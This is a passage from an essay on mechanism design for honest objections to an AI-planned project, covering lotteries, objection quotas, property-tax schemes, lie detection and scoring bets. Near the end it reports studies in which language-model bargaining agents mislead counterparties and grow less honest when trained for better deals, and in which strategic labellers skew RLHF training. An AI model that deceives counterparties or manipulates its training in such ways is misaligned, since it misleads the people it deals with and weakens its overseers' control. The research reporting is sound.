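Suppose the AI responds to an objection with a lottery. With probability 1/4, it builds the barrier and pays the farmer 30. Otherwise it drops the project for good. A farmer who would gain 10 from the barrier gets 10 by consenting. If he feigns a loss, he has a 1/4 chance of getting 40, his own 10 plus the payment of 30. That is also worth 10 on average, so he has no reason to lie. A farmer who would lose 30 breaks even either way, so the veto still protects him. If the two types of farmer are equally likely, the average total benefit is 1/2 × 110 + 1/2 × 1/4 × 70 = 63.75.

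One quarter is also the point at which the farmer began to bluff when talks could break down by accident, but here the AI chooses the odds.

Using those odds to prevent lies does not always give the highest average benefit. If the AI kept negotiating and the talks survived a refusal 80 per cent of the time, every farmer would object and the average benefit would be 0.8 × 90 = 72. The draw gives a higher average only if the talks would otherwise survive less than about 71 per cent of the time.

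The AI can improve the odds by paying people who consent. If it pays them 10, a farmer who stands to gain gets 20 by being honest, so the AI can build after half of all objections without tempting him to lie, and the average benefit rises to 72.5. If it pays them 30, it can build every time, which is the same as making a fixed offer of 30 at the start. With one farmer, the town does best by paying in full, so a draw is more useful when the town can't afford that, as with four farmers.

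Yudkowsky reached a similar rule by considering how two programs should bargain if they could read each other's code. In his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, full cooperation is worth 12 to each side and no cooperation is worth 8. A program that accepts 9 while the other takes 14 will keep getting that offer. Yudkowsky proposed accepting less than you consider fair only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have under the fair deal. If the fair deal is 12 each, you could accept 10 while the other side gets 11, but you should not accept 11 while it gets 13.

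*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a rule for the odds, which the 2013 post did not. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks an equal split is fair and the proposer offers her $4, she accepts about 83 per cent of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got by offering half. The rule sets her chance of accepting just below his fair share divided by the share he is trying to take. For a farmer who would get 10 honestly and is trying to get 40, the chance is just below one quarter.

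People already discourage low offers in a similar way. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers and 45 per cent of $3 offers, so proposers averaged $4.80 when they offered half and $3.15 when they offered $3.

The farmer's case is harder than the ultimatum game for two reasons. First, a false objection could quadruple his gain, so the AI has to refuse deals to three-quarters of objectors, including sincere ones, to make lying unprofitable. In the ultimatum game, a $4 offer fails only about one time in six. Second, both players in that game know how much money is at stake, whereas the AI needs to know what the farmer would gain by answering honestly. If he would gain only 2, a successful false objection would bring him 32, and the chance of building after an objection would have to fall to one in sixteen. The AI must also cap the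 payment at 30, because a farmer with a real loss would inflate his claim for any chance of more.

The draw must also be final. Yudkowsky warns in the 2013 post that the penalty must account for the other side's further opportunities. If the AI returned a year later with the same plan and held a second draw, the farmer's chance of being paid would rise to seven in sixteen, and a false objection would be worth 17.5.

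Yudkowsky deliberately accepted some waste in his design. He was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can both avoid waste entirely and give people no reason to lie about what they want, so he aimed to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

### A limited number of paid objections

Someone who faces many proposals may object too often, and the AI can limit how often they gain by objecting. Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005) gives an example in which two people must choose between two options. Getting the preferred option is worth 1 to someone who cares a little and 2 to someone who cares a lot. If they disagree, the better result is the one preferred by whoever cares more, but with a single decision both claim to care a lot. If they instead face two such decisions, and each may claim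 to care a lot about only one, someone who cares more about the first does best to say so, because winning it is worth 2 and winning the other is worth only 1.

With more decisions, the AI can require each person to claim to care a lot only as often as people really do. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as the number of linked decisions grows, every equilibrium gives people close to what they would get if everyone were honest. The method works without payments, including for the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. If the two trade separate objects and must claim each possible value equally often, the share of wrong decisions falls towards zero as the number of objects grows.

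In the flood example, suppose one farmer faces twenty barriers, each equally likely to bring him a gain of 10 or a loss of 30. The AI will pay him 30 for an objection, but only ten times. He will use all ten, so the town pays 300, an average of 15 per barrier instead of the 30 it would pay under a fixed offer. The limit also makes larger groups affordable. With four farmers, the town would pay an average of 60 per barrier instead of 120, and all the barriers could go ahead.

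The limit doesn't remove every false objection, since a farmer with only seven real losses will feign three more. Because he collects 300 whichever barriers he objects to, he has no reason to lie about which ones hurt him, but no strong reason to be honest either. If the concession were instead a change of plan that repaired real damage and was of little use otherwise, he would save his objections for the barriers that hurt him.

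However, the scheme fails if the farmer can also veto any barrier without using up one of his objections. Suppose he would gain from ten barriers and lose from ten. If he is honest, he gets 100. If he uses his ten paid objections on the barriers that help him and vetoes the others, he gets 400, and the town loses ten worthwhile barriers. The AI could count unpaid refusals towards the limit, but then a farmer who had used up his ten objections could not refuse anything.

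Jackson and Sonnenschein acknowledge that people could manipulate the scheme by lying about some decisions and opting out of others, so they let people opt out only from the whole package, after seeing the results. In their example, a seller happens to place a high value on all 500 objects she is supposed to trade. The rule would force her to understate many of those values and sell at a loss, so she can withdraw and keep everything.

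In the flood example, a farmer who loses from twelve of the twenty barriers gets no compensation for two of them, but he still comes out 20 ahead. With thirteen losses he would be 20 behind, so he would reject the package, and the town would lose all twenty barriers. The chance that a given farmer rejects the package is about 13 per cent with twenty barriers and 0.6 per cent with 100. But a larger group is more likely to include someone that unlucky. If 400 farmers faced 100 barriers and their losses were independent, the chance that at least one of them rejected the package would be about nine in ten.

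Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest loosening the limit slightly so that few people run out of objections. With 100 barriers, allowing 60 paid objections instead of 50 would leave fewer than 2 per cent of farmers short, but it would cost the town an extra 3 per farmer for each barrier.

All of this depends on knowing how often people suffer real losses. A farmer at the bottom of the valley might lose from sixteen of the twenty barriers. With ten paid objections he would end up 140 behind, and more projects would increase his losses. A farmer on higher ground who loses from four could feign six objections and end up 340 ahead. The AI could allow the first farmer more objections if flood maps showed he was at greater risk, but it could not rely on his word. Engelmann and Grimm (2006) point out in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?* that people can get a higher limit by claiming to care a lot about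 almost everything.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) also stress in *Linking Mechanisms* that setting the right limit takes precise knowledge. In a later version, *Quota Mechanisms*, they calculate how much damage a wrong estimate can do. They also prove that no other rule without payments can guarantee fewer mistakes when the number of decisions is limited.

Engelmann and Grimm tested a limit in the laboratory. For 40 rounds, they paired students at random to choose between two versions of a project. The two students always wanted different versions, and getting the preferred one was equally likely to be worth 30 or 60 pence. The computer chose the version favoured by whoever claimed the stronger preference and flipped a coin if the claims were equal.

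With no limit on how often they could claim a strong preference, students with a weak one admitted it only 7 per cent of the time. With a limit of 20 such claims, they admitted it 86 per cent of the time. Efficiency rose from 52 to 87 per cent, on a scale where 50 means everyone always exaggerates and 100 means everyone is honest. The remaining losses arose partly because some students used up their strong claims too early and others saved them for too long.

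Repeated dealings alone hardly helped. Students who kept the same partner for all 40 rounds admitted weak preferences only 12 per cent of the time, and those who could choose their partners admitted them 31 per cent of the time. The published version, *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (2012), reports the same pattern. But nobody in the experiment had a veto, and the experimenters set both the limit and the true frequency of strong preferences, so the two matched.

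Storable votes, a similar idea, let people save their votes on minor decisions and cast them on ones they care about more. In an experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), voters did almost as well as theory predicted, even though the best strategy is hard to calculate. But enough opposing votes can still defeat someone who cares strongly about a decision, so storable votes don't give anyone a veto.

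### Charging for the value people claim

A flat fee for objecting would not separate honest farmers from bluffers. The fee would have to be 30 to deter a farmer who gains, and that would take back everything the AI paid to a farmer with a real loss. The charge therefore has to depend on what people claim.

DeSantis and colleagues tested two property taxes of this kind. Under declared assessment, which Plassmann and Tideman proposed, an owner names a price, pays tax on it, and must sell to any developer who will pay it. Suppose her land has a 40 per cent chance of selling at a price of about 100. Raising the price by 1 gains her 0.40 on average, so the government sets the tax to rise by 0.40 as well. The extra tax cancels the gain, leaving only the change in her chance of a sale. If the land is worth 100 to her, a higher price can only lose her a sale she would have wanted, and a lower one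 might force her to sell at a loss.

Under revealed assessment, which Miceli, Segerson and Sirmans proposed, owners can still refuse to sell, but the government then taxes the land on the highest offer they turned down. In the experiment the tax rate was 10 per cent, so an owner who turned down 135,000 owed 13,500 instead of the usual 10,000.

Each version of the experiment had 30 negotiations, and the land was worth more to the buyer than to the sellers in 24 of them.

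| | Ordinary tax | Revealed assessment | Declared assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out for more than their value | 48% | 52% | 94% |
| Average amount above value, among those sellers | 53,702 | 26,454 | 73,607 |
| Worthwhile purchases completed | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Gains from trade compared with the ordinary tax | – | +22% (not statistically significant) | +124% |

Declared assessment more than doubled the gains, even though nearly every seller overstated the value of their land. The average overstatement was about 41,500, excluding one group that raised the average because everyone in it asked for at least a million.

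Sellers could reduce their taxes by all naming high prices, but only three of the 30 groups discussed doing so. Most sellers assumed the point was to sell for more than their land was worth. They used the chat to agree on prices that totaled less than they expected the buyer to pay, so most worthwhile sales still went through.

The tax may explain only a small part of the gains. Under declared assessment, a computer replaced the buyer and bought the land whenever it was worth more than the total of the declared prices. Nobody could make low offers, drag out the talks or give up, whereas human buyers under the ordinary tax often got discouraged and stopped early.

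Declared assessment also replaces the veto with a right to name a price, and the owner must pay tax on that price even if nobody buys. DeSantis and colleagues calculated that if all four owners in a group honestly declared land worth 125,000, each would owe 93,750. They returned the tax money to sellers in other groups, so the participants didn't bear the full cost. A family that would not give up a burial ground at any price would have to keep paying tax on an enormous figure. Revealed assessment lets the family refuse, but every generous offer would raise its taxes, just as it would raise a bluffer's.

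### Paying to change the decision

Kominers and Weyl would charge owners only when their objections change the outcome. Under the concordance mechanism, each owner receives a share of the buyer's offer, fixed in advance. Owners report what their plots are worth to them, and the sale goes ahead if the offer is at least the sum of those values. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that change causes the other owners.

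Suppose a buyer offers 300 for three plots, to be split equally among their owners. The plots are worth 60, 70 and 150 to them, a total of 280, so the sale goes ahead and the third owner receives 100 for land worth 150 to her. She could stop the sale by claiming that her plot was worth more than 170, but she would then owe a tax equal to the gains the other two would lose, 40 and 30. Paying 70 is worse than losing 50 on the sale, so she has no reason to lie. If her plot were really worth 200, she would lose 100 by selling, so she would block the sale honestly and pay the 70.

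The owners as a group never sell for less than their land is worth to them, but an individual owner has weaker protection. Kominers and Weyl's 2011 summary describes it as guaranteeing each person roughly what her land appears to be worth, judging by everything except her own report. The mechanism's fairness therefore depends on the shares. The designer needs to know roughly what share of the total value each plot represents, but not what the plot is worth to its owner.

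The benefit of relaxing individual consent depends on the size of the group. Suppose the town offers its whole benefit of 100 to the four upstream farmers in equal shares. A farmer who gains from the barrier then ends up with 35, and one who loses ends up 5 below the status quo. The barrier goes ahead whenever at least one farmer gains, which is the efficient rule. If exactly one gains, his report decides whether it goes ahead, so he pays a tax of 15, equal to the others' combined losses. If that money leaves the group, the average total benefit is 57.5, slightly less than the 59.5 the best draw achieved without leaving anyone below the status quo.

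With 400 farmers and a town benefit of 25 per farmer, however, a rule that met the other demands and respected every veto could build the barrier less than 2 per cent of the time. Concordance would almost always build it. The average net benefit would be about 6,000, though about half the farmers would end up 5 worse off. Any one of them could still block it, but only by claiming a loss of about 6,000 and paying about as much in tax, so individual vetoes would hardly matter.

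Kominers and Weyl suggest returning part of the tax to the owners, although some money could be left over and owners could still manipulate the result. Another version charges each owner for the harm their report would be expected to cause, so the owners can get all the tax back. But the designer must know how likely the possible values are, and honesty is the best choice only if the other owners are honest.

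Theory does not always predict which rule will work best. In *Flip a coin or vote?*, an experiment on group decisions, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) found that the theoretically optimal rule was less robust than simple majority voting.

### People who cannot afford to object

If objecting costs money, the poor will find it hardest to object. A rich owner whose plot was worth 200 could pay the 70 to stop the sale, while a poor owner with as much to lose might not have the money. Rich and poor people may also put different prices on the same hardship. A rich person might name 60 and a poor person 30, because the poor person needs the money more. A rule that adds up these figures then gives the poor person's loss half the weight.

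*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) distinguishes how much people are willing to pay from how much weight society gives to their welfare. It shows that selling scarce public resources below the market price, or giving them away, reduces the total benefit but can make the result fairer. The designer in the paper's model cannot observe the welfare weights but can see a public label for each person. An AI might similarly reduce the charge for people on low incomes. A poor owner could then block some sales worth more in money than the land, but that may be justified if money understates what she would lose.

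Another option is to return the money people pay. In *One Man, One Bid* (2016), people buy votes at a quadratic cost, so two votes cost four times as much as one, and everyone receives a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid. In the paper's model, this shifts money from those who gain from a decision to those who lose, and everyone does better than under simple majority voting. But rebates don't help someone who can't afford to buy votes, and the paper compares its system with majority rule, where nobody has a veto.

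Limiting how many objections each person can be paid for avoids charging a fee, and the limit can be the same for rich and poor. Poor people may still reach it first if they live on cheaper land that floods more often. The AI could also ask objectors for time instead of money, as countries did when they required alternative service from conscientious objectors, but some people have little time to spare.

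The AI could protect the poor more directly by letting anyone refuse for free as long as they ask for nothing in return. This is compatible with never conceding, and with a draw for those who want payment. But if paid objections are limited, people could use them to collect money on plans they like and veto the rest for free. Under concordance, a single free refusal could again block a plan that affects hundreds of people.

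## Could an AI recognise sincere objectors?

The methods so far reduce the reward for a false objection without judging whether any particular objection is true. If an AI could tell which farmers would lose from the flood barrier, it could compensate only those farmers, and the town would pay far less. The AI might find evidence in what people say, what they do, or signals they do not control, such as a survey of the ground.

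### What people say

People who rely on intuition detect lies only slightly better than chance. Computers do better with written statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 programs for telling true statements from false ones. When half the statements were true, the programs classified 74.4 per cent correctly on average. Human assessors who score a statement against a fixed list of criteria do nearly as well, at about 70 per cent.

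More advanced AI has hardly raised this figure. Smaller language models, which researchers often train further on examples of lies, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical methods. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than those methods, perhaps because researchers mostly just asked them for a verdict. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so newer models may do better.

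Accuracy also tends to fall outside the original test. Loconte and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of programs had been tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and that switching datasets lowers accuracy by about 5 points on average. Accuracy can fall to chance when the subject changes, for example when a program trained on false opinions is used to detect false statements about intentions. Some of the original scores are also suspect. In the most widely reused collection of fake reviews, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by detecting differences between the two sources.

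Few of these studies resemble the farmer's case. Four in ten used fake reviews, and only one in eight used statements that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. Nobody can fully check a farmer's account of what his land means to him.

An inflated objection is harder still to detect, because most of it is true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) studied this kind of deception, where people embed lies in otherwise accurate accounts. The best program tested, a language model trained on such accounts, was right 64 per cent of the time. A ready-made model for detecting deception was right 56 per cent of the time and caught only about a third of the deceptive accounts.

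The value of a lie detector also depends on how common lies are. Loconte and colleagues estimate that the programs would be right 83.6 per cent of the time if nine statements in ten were true. An AI that believed everyone would then make fewer mistakes, because it would be right 90 per cent of the time.

Even a fairly accurate detector would not stop people from lying if there were no penalty for a failed lie. Suppose the AI judges farmers' claims correctly 75 per cent of the time. It pays 30 when it believes a claimed loss and otherwise offers the barrier with no payment. A farmer who would gain 10 from the barrier can feign a loss and collect the payment a quarter of the time. When the AI doesn't believe him, he accepts the barrier without payment. He averages 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5, compared with 10 if he is honest. The AI also wrongly doubts a quarter of the farmers with real losses,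 who then veto a worthwhile barrier.

### What people do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which guides an AI better. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, and then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The subjects then made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang checked how many the AI could predict.

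With no information about a subject, the AI correctly predicted 65 per cent of the new choices. With the subject's written instructions it predicted 71 per cent, and with the subject's earlier choices 74 per cent. Two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions, provided they were not from the easiest questions. The instructions seem to have led to less accurate predictions than the earlier choices because people find it hard to describe what they want. When an AI wrote the instructions after looking at a subject's choices, accuracy rose to 73 per cent.

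These are averages, but written instructions worked better for 28 per cent of the subjects. Among those for whom the kind of evidence made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better kind, which is not reliably better than chance. So an AI that let each farmer choose between submitting a written statement and submitting his past record would not necessarily understand him better.

When an AI had both the instructions and the choices, and the two pointed to different answers, it followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on the language model Claude and 49 per cent of the time if it ran on GPT-5.4. Whether an AI believed a farmer's words over his record might therefore depend on which company had trained it.

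The subjects had no reason to mislead the AI, because they earned more when it understood them, whereas a farmer who wants compensation for a loss he won't suffer earns more by misleading it. If he knows the AI is watching what he does, he can change his behaviour as well as his words. Suppose farmers who expect losses usually spend 20 on moving their grain stores uphill. A farmer who would gain from the barrier could move his store too, and still be 10 better off if that won him a payment of 30.

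Conduct is better evidence if it would cost more than 30 to imitate or took place before anyone proposed the barrier. The AI could check what the farmer paid for his land, or whether he had been growing crops on the fields that might flood. But such records are only a rough guide. Even in the experiment, where the AI had 13 recent choices of the same kind and the subjects were trying to help, it got about a quarter of its predictions wrong.

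### Betting on a weak signal

A signal that people cannot control can deter lies even if it is often wrong. Cremer and McLean (1988) studied auctions in which bidders have information about one another that the seller lacks. They showed that the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew exactly what each bidder would pay by attaching a lottery to each bid, but only if it can construct lotteries with the right properties.

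The same idea works with the flood barrier. Suppose an engineer surveys the ground after the farmer has said whether he will gain or lose. The survey has a 60 per cent chance of being right in either case. As before, the AI pays 30 to a farmer who reports a loss. It also makes every farmer take a bet, which pays him 60 if the survey matches his report and costs him 90 if it doesn't.

| | Survey agrees with him | Survey disagrees | Average result of the bet |
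|---|---|---|---|
| Honest farmer | 60% chance of receiving 60 | 40% chance of paying 90 | 36 − 36 = 0 |
| Lying farmer | 40% chance of receiving 60 | 60% chance of paying 90 | 24 − 54 = −30 |

A farmer who feigns a loss gains 30 in compensation and loses 30 on the bet, so he does no better on average than by being honest. Slightly larger stakes would leave him worse off for lying. A farmer with a real loss gets his 30 back and breaks even on average.

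The town now compensates only real losses, so with four farmers it pays an average of 60, as it did under the limit on paid objections. The earlier theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only cases where the AI has no outside evidence about each person's value.

In general, suppose a lie wins L and the signal is right with probability q, which must be more than one half. The bet should pay L(1 − q)/(2q − 1) when the signal agrees with the report and cost Lq/(2q − 1) when it disagrees. Almost any such signal works in principle, but the stakes rise steeply as the signal gets weaker. If a survey were right 51 per cent of the time, farmers would have to risk losing 765 over a claim worth 30.

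### A test with brain scans

*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory trial of a scheme of this kind. A public good is something everyone can use whether or not they help pay for it, so people have a reason to understate what it is worth to them.

The experimenters told each subject what an imaginary public good was worth to them, which was either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 per group member. A computer recorded each subject's brain activity in a scanner and later used it to classify the value as low or high. Subjects reported their own value, and the group got the good only if the reported values added up to more than its cost. A subject whose report differed from the computer's classification paid a higher tax.

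The subjects learned that the computer had been right 60 per cent of the time in an earlier trial. In the main experiment it was right only 56 per cent of the time, but the subjects estimated its accuracy at 64 per cent. Nearly all of them were honest. They misreported low values 3.5 per cent of the time and high values 0.5 per cent. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 23 per cent under the best rule that Krajbich and colleagues could design without the scans.

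This is good evidence that people respond to a weak signal as the theory predicts, but only ten people took part. They got no feedback during the experiment, so they could not discover that the scans were less accurate than they believed. If they had thought the accuracy was below 55 per cent, those with high values would have had a reason to lie.

The computer's task was also easier than judging a real objection would be for an AI, because it only had to tell low numbers from high ones soon after they appeared on a screen. Scans may reveal less about how much people themselves value something. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports no clear correlation between what people said environmental projects were worth to them and activity in the brain areas that usually track value, possibly because people work out such values in different ways.

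### What a wrong signal costs

In the flood example, an honest farmer breaks even on the bet only on average. The survey contradicts 40 per cent of honest farmers, and each of them must pay 90. If such a farmer lost 30 from the barrier and received 30 in compensation, he would end up 90 below the status quo even though he told the truth. He would have been better off if he could have vetoed the barrier after seeing the survey.

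So the scheme protects a veto only in a weak sense. A farmer can refuse to take part before the survey, when he expects to break even, but he must give up the right to refuse afterwards. Danau and Vinella point out that the early work on such lotteries applied to people without limited liability, meaning people with no cap on their losses. A farmer who could still refuse after the survey would have his losses capped at zero. The brain-scan experiment had the same weakness, since its rules required only that honest people expect to gain on average, and even this was guaranteed only if the scans were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

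The survey still helps the AI if the veto must hold after the fact, but it helps less. For example, the AI can improve the draw described earlier, in which it built the barrier and paid 30 after a quarter of objections and otherwise dropped the project for good. If the survey is right 60 per cent of the time, the AI can restrict the draw to objections that the survey supports and build after 62.5 per cent of those. A farmer who feigns a loss then has a 0.4 × 0.625 = 25 per cent chance of being paid, so he still has no reason to lie. A sincere objector's chance of a deal rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

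| Accuracy of the survey | Bet: farmer receives if it agrees | Bet: farmer pays if it disagrees | Draw: sincere objector's chance of a deal | Draw: average total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No bet works | No bet works | 25% | 63.8 |
| 60% | 60 | 90 | 37.5% | 68.1 |
| 75% | 15 | 45 | 75% | 81.3 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 33.75 | 92% | 87.1 |

The bet lets the AI build every time, for an average total benefit of 90, but it makes some honest people pay. The draw never leaves anyone worse off than the status quo, but some sincere objectors get no deal and the town loses the barrier. With a signal that is 60 per cent accurate, the draw is only slightly better than having no signal. At 75 per cent, about the accuracy that lie detectors achieve on text under favourable conditions, the draw would recover most of the loss.

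The AI's errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If it judges a farmer partly by what similar farmers have wanted, it will tend to misjudge those with unusual values, such as a woman whose family is buried in a field that would otherwise be worth little. A veto is meant to protect people like her, but the AI would be most likely to mistake their sincere objections for feigned ones.

### When people know how the AI judges them

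These calculations assume that the signal stays as accurate as it was when the AI tested it. The AI has to tell people about the bet for it to deter them, but once they know, they have a reason to interfere with the signal. A farmer can change what he writes to the AI more easily than he can change the slope of his land. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a lie classifier was right less than half the time once people or a language model had reworded statements to mislead it.

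A small drop in accuracy can be enough to make lying worthwhile. Suppose the AI sets the stakes at 60 and 90 for a survey it believes is right 60 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 56 per cent, as in the brain-scan experiment. Honest farmers now lose an average of 6 on the bet, and liars lose 24 instead of 30. A farmer who would gain 10 from the barrier averages 4 if he is honest and 16 if he feigns a loss. The AI would be rewarding liars at the expense of honest farmers, and could discover this only if it had another way to learn who was telling the truth.

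Someone who intends to be honest has a reason to cooperate with a scan. Krajbich and colleagues note that honest subjects in their experiment earned more when the scans were more accurate. But a person who is still deciding whether to lie might profit more by spoiling the signal first.

Neighbours are another source of evidence, since farmers along the same stretch of river often gain or lose together. The AI could replace the survey with a neighbour's report and pay both farmers when their reports agree. But if both claimed to lose, their reports would agree, and each would collect 30 in compensation and 60 from the bet. This adds to Lehrer and Neeman's doubts about such bets in large groups.

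Nor would an accurate signal expose a farmer who had bound himself by contract to refuse, because he really would lose by consenting.

### Feedback that trains an AI

An AI may learn what people want, or what a sincere objection looks like, from feedback people give during training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labellers compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer, and developers train the AI to produce responses that score well by those comparisons. Labellers who care how the AI will behave may misreport their preferences to influence it. In 2020, researchers were studying a related problem called multi-principal assistance games, in which one machine must serve several people whose wishes it has to learn.

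*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategy-proof. Under one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting AI almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the example behind the proof, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others. He gains a large influence over the result by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the AI's behaviour that nobody, himself included, cares about.

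Strategy-proof training can also lose much of the possible benefit. The paper proves that, with k labellers, any strategy-proof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the greatest possible benefit. This limit stems from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one fixed labeller, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

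The paper's own method avoids the worst case by assuming that the AI can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives to a feature and uses the median. Suppose three labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4, and the third labeller could raise it to 31 by claiming a weight of 90, but the median would still be 2. People can still gain a little by lying, because the AI has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. That gain shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the full range of the AI's possible behaviour.

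*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the form every strategy-proof method must take if each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of such features. Other people's reports determine each person's menu of possible behaviours. The AI must then choose a single behaviour that is every person's favourite on their own menu. Nobody can add to their own menu by lying, so they have no reason to lie.

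One method of this kind takes a separate vote on each choice the AI may face and counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly, so nobody gains by exaggerating. These votes could in principle require unanimity, which would preserve a veto, but they would still ignore how much people cared, as does the rule that follows the most reluctant person. Another method follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, which leaves everyone else without a veto.

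Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set a less demanding goal, which is to let people gain by misreporting but limit how much influence a group can win that way. Under the strictest version, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population can get its favourite option at most 1 per cent of the time. This limit suits an AI that answers many questions for many people, but not a unanimity rule, where a single person who prefers the status quo can secure it every time.

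Developers can also train an AI to design the payments itself. During training, a program searches for profitable lies and the AI adjusts its payment rule until the search finds few. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the search may miss some lies, so a rule can appear to reward honesty in training and then fail against people who search harder for ways to gain by lying. An AI that relied on such a rule could not prove that its objectors had nothing to gain by lying.

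### AI agents that bargain for people

Many people may eventually have AI agents negotiate for them, so the AI that wants to build the barrier might never hear from the farmer directly. The farmer's agent may exaggerate the farmer's objection even if the farmer has told it the truth and never asked it to lie.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. One copy played the buyer and another the seller, each with a private reservation price. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Another language model, which could see the true prices, rated the bargainers' honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true statements, and 2 keeping quiet about unfavourable facts.

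When one side knew both prices, its average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the model. When each side knew only its own price, as the farmer does, average scores ranged from about 1.0 to 1.8. So the agents usually misled each other without quite lying. This did them little good, because the side that knew both prices generally got less than half the gain. But when the researchers trained agents to earn more, they got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together reduced the total gain. Companies that sell bargaining agents will presumably want them to get good deals, so the agents people use may be more deceptive than the untrained ones in this test.

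A false opening claim may also work better on an AI than it should. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that negotiated over several issues at once. The models could work out what the other side cared about, but the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each issue mattered to the two sides. If the AI bargained this way with the farmers' agents, a farmer whose agent opened with an extreme demand might get more than a neighbour with a larger loss.

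Lies by an AI agent are easier to detect in one respect, because its instructions are in writing. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI agents, uses a language model to look for lies by comparing each agent's statements with its instructions. The model counts an agent as lying if the agent misstates its own limits or alternatives, or invents an authority, such as a boss who has forbidden a concession. An AI seeking consent to build a barrier could insist on seeing the instructions of every agent that objected. But farmers would soon learn to lie in the instructions. A farmer who would gain 10 could tell his agent that he would lose 30, and the agent would repeat the claim in good faith.
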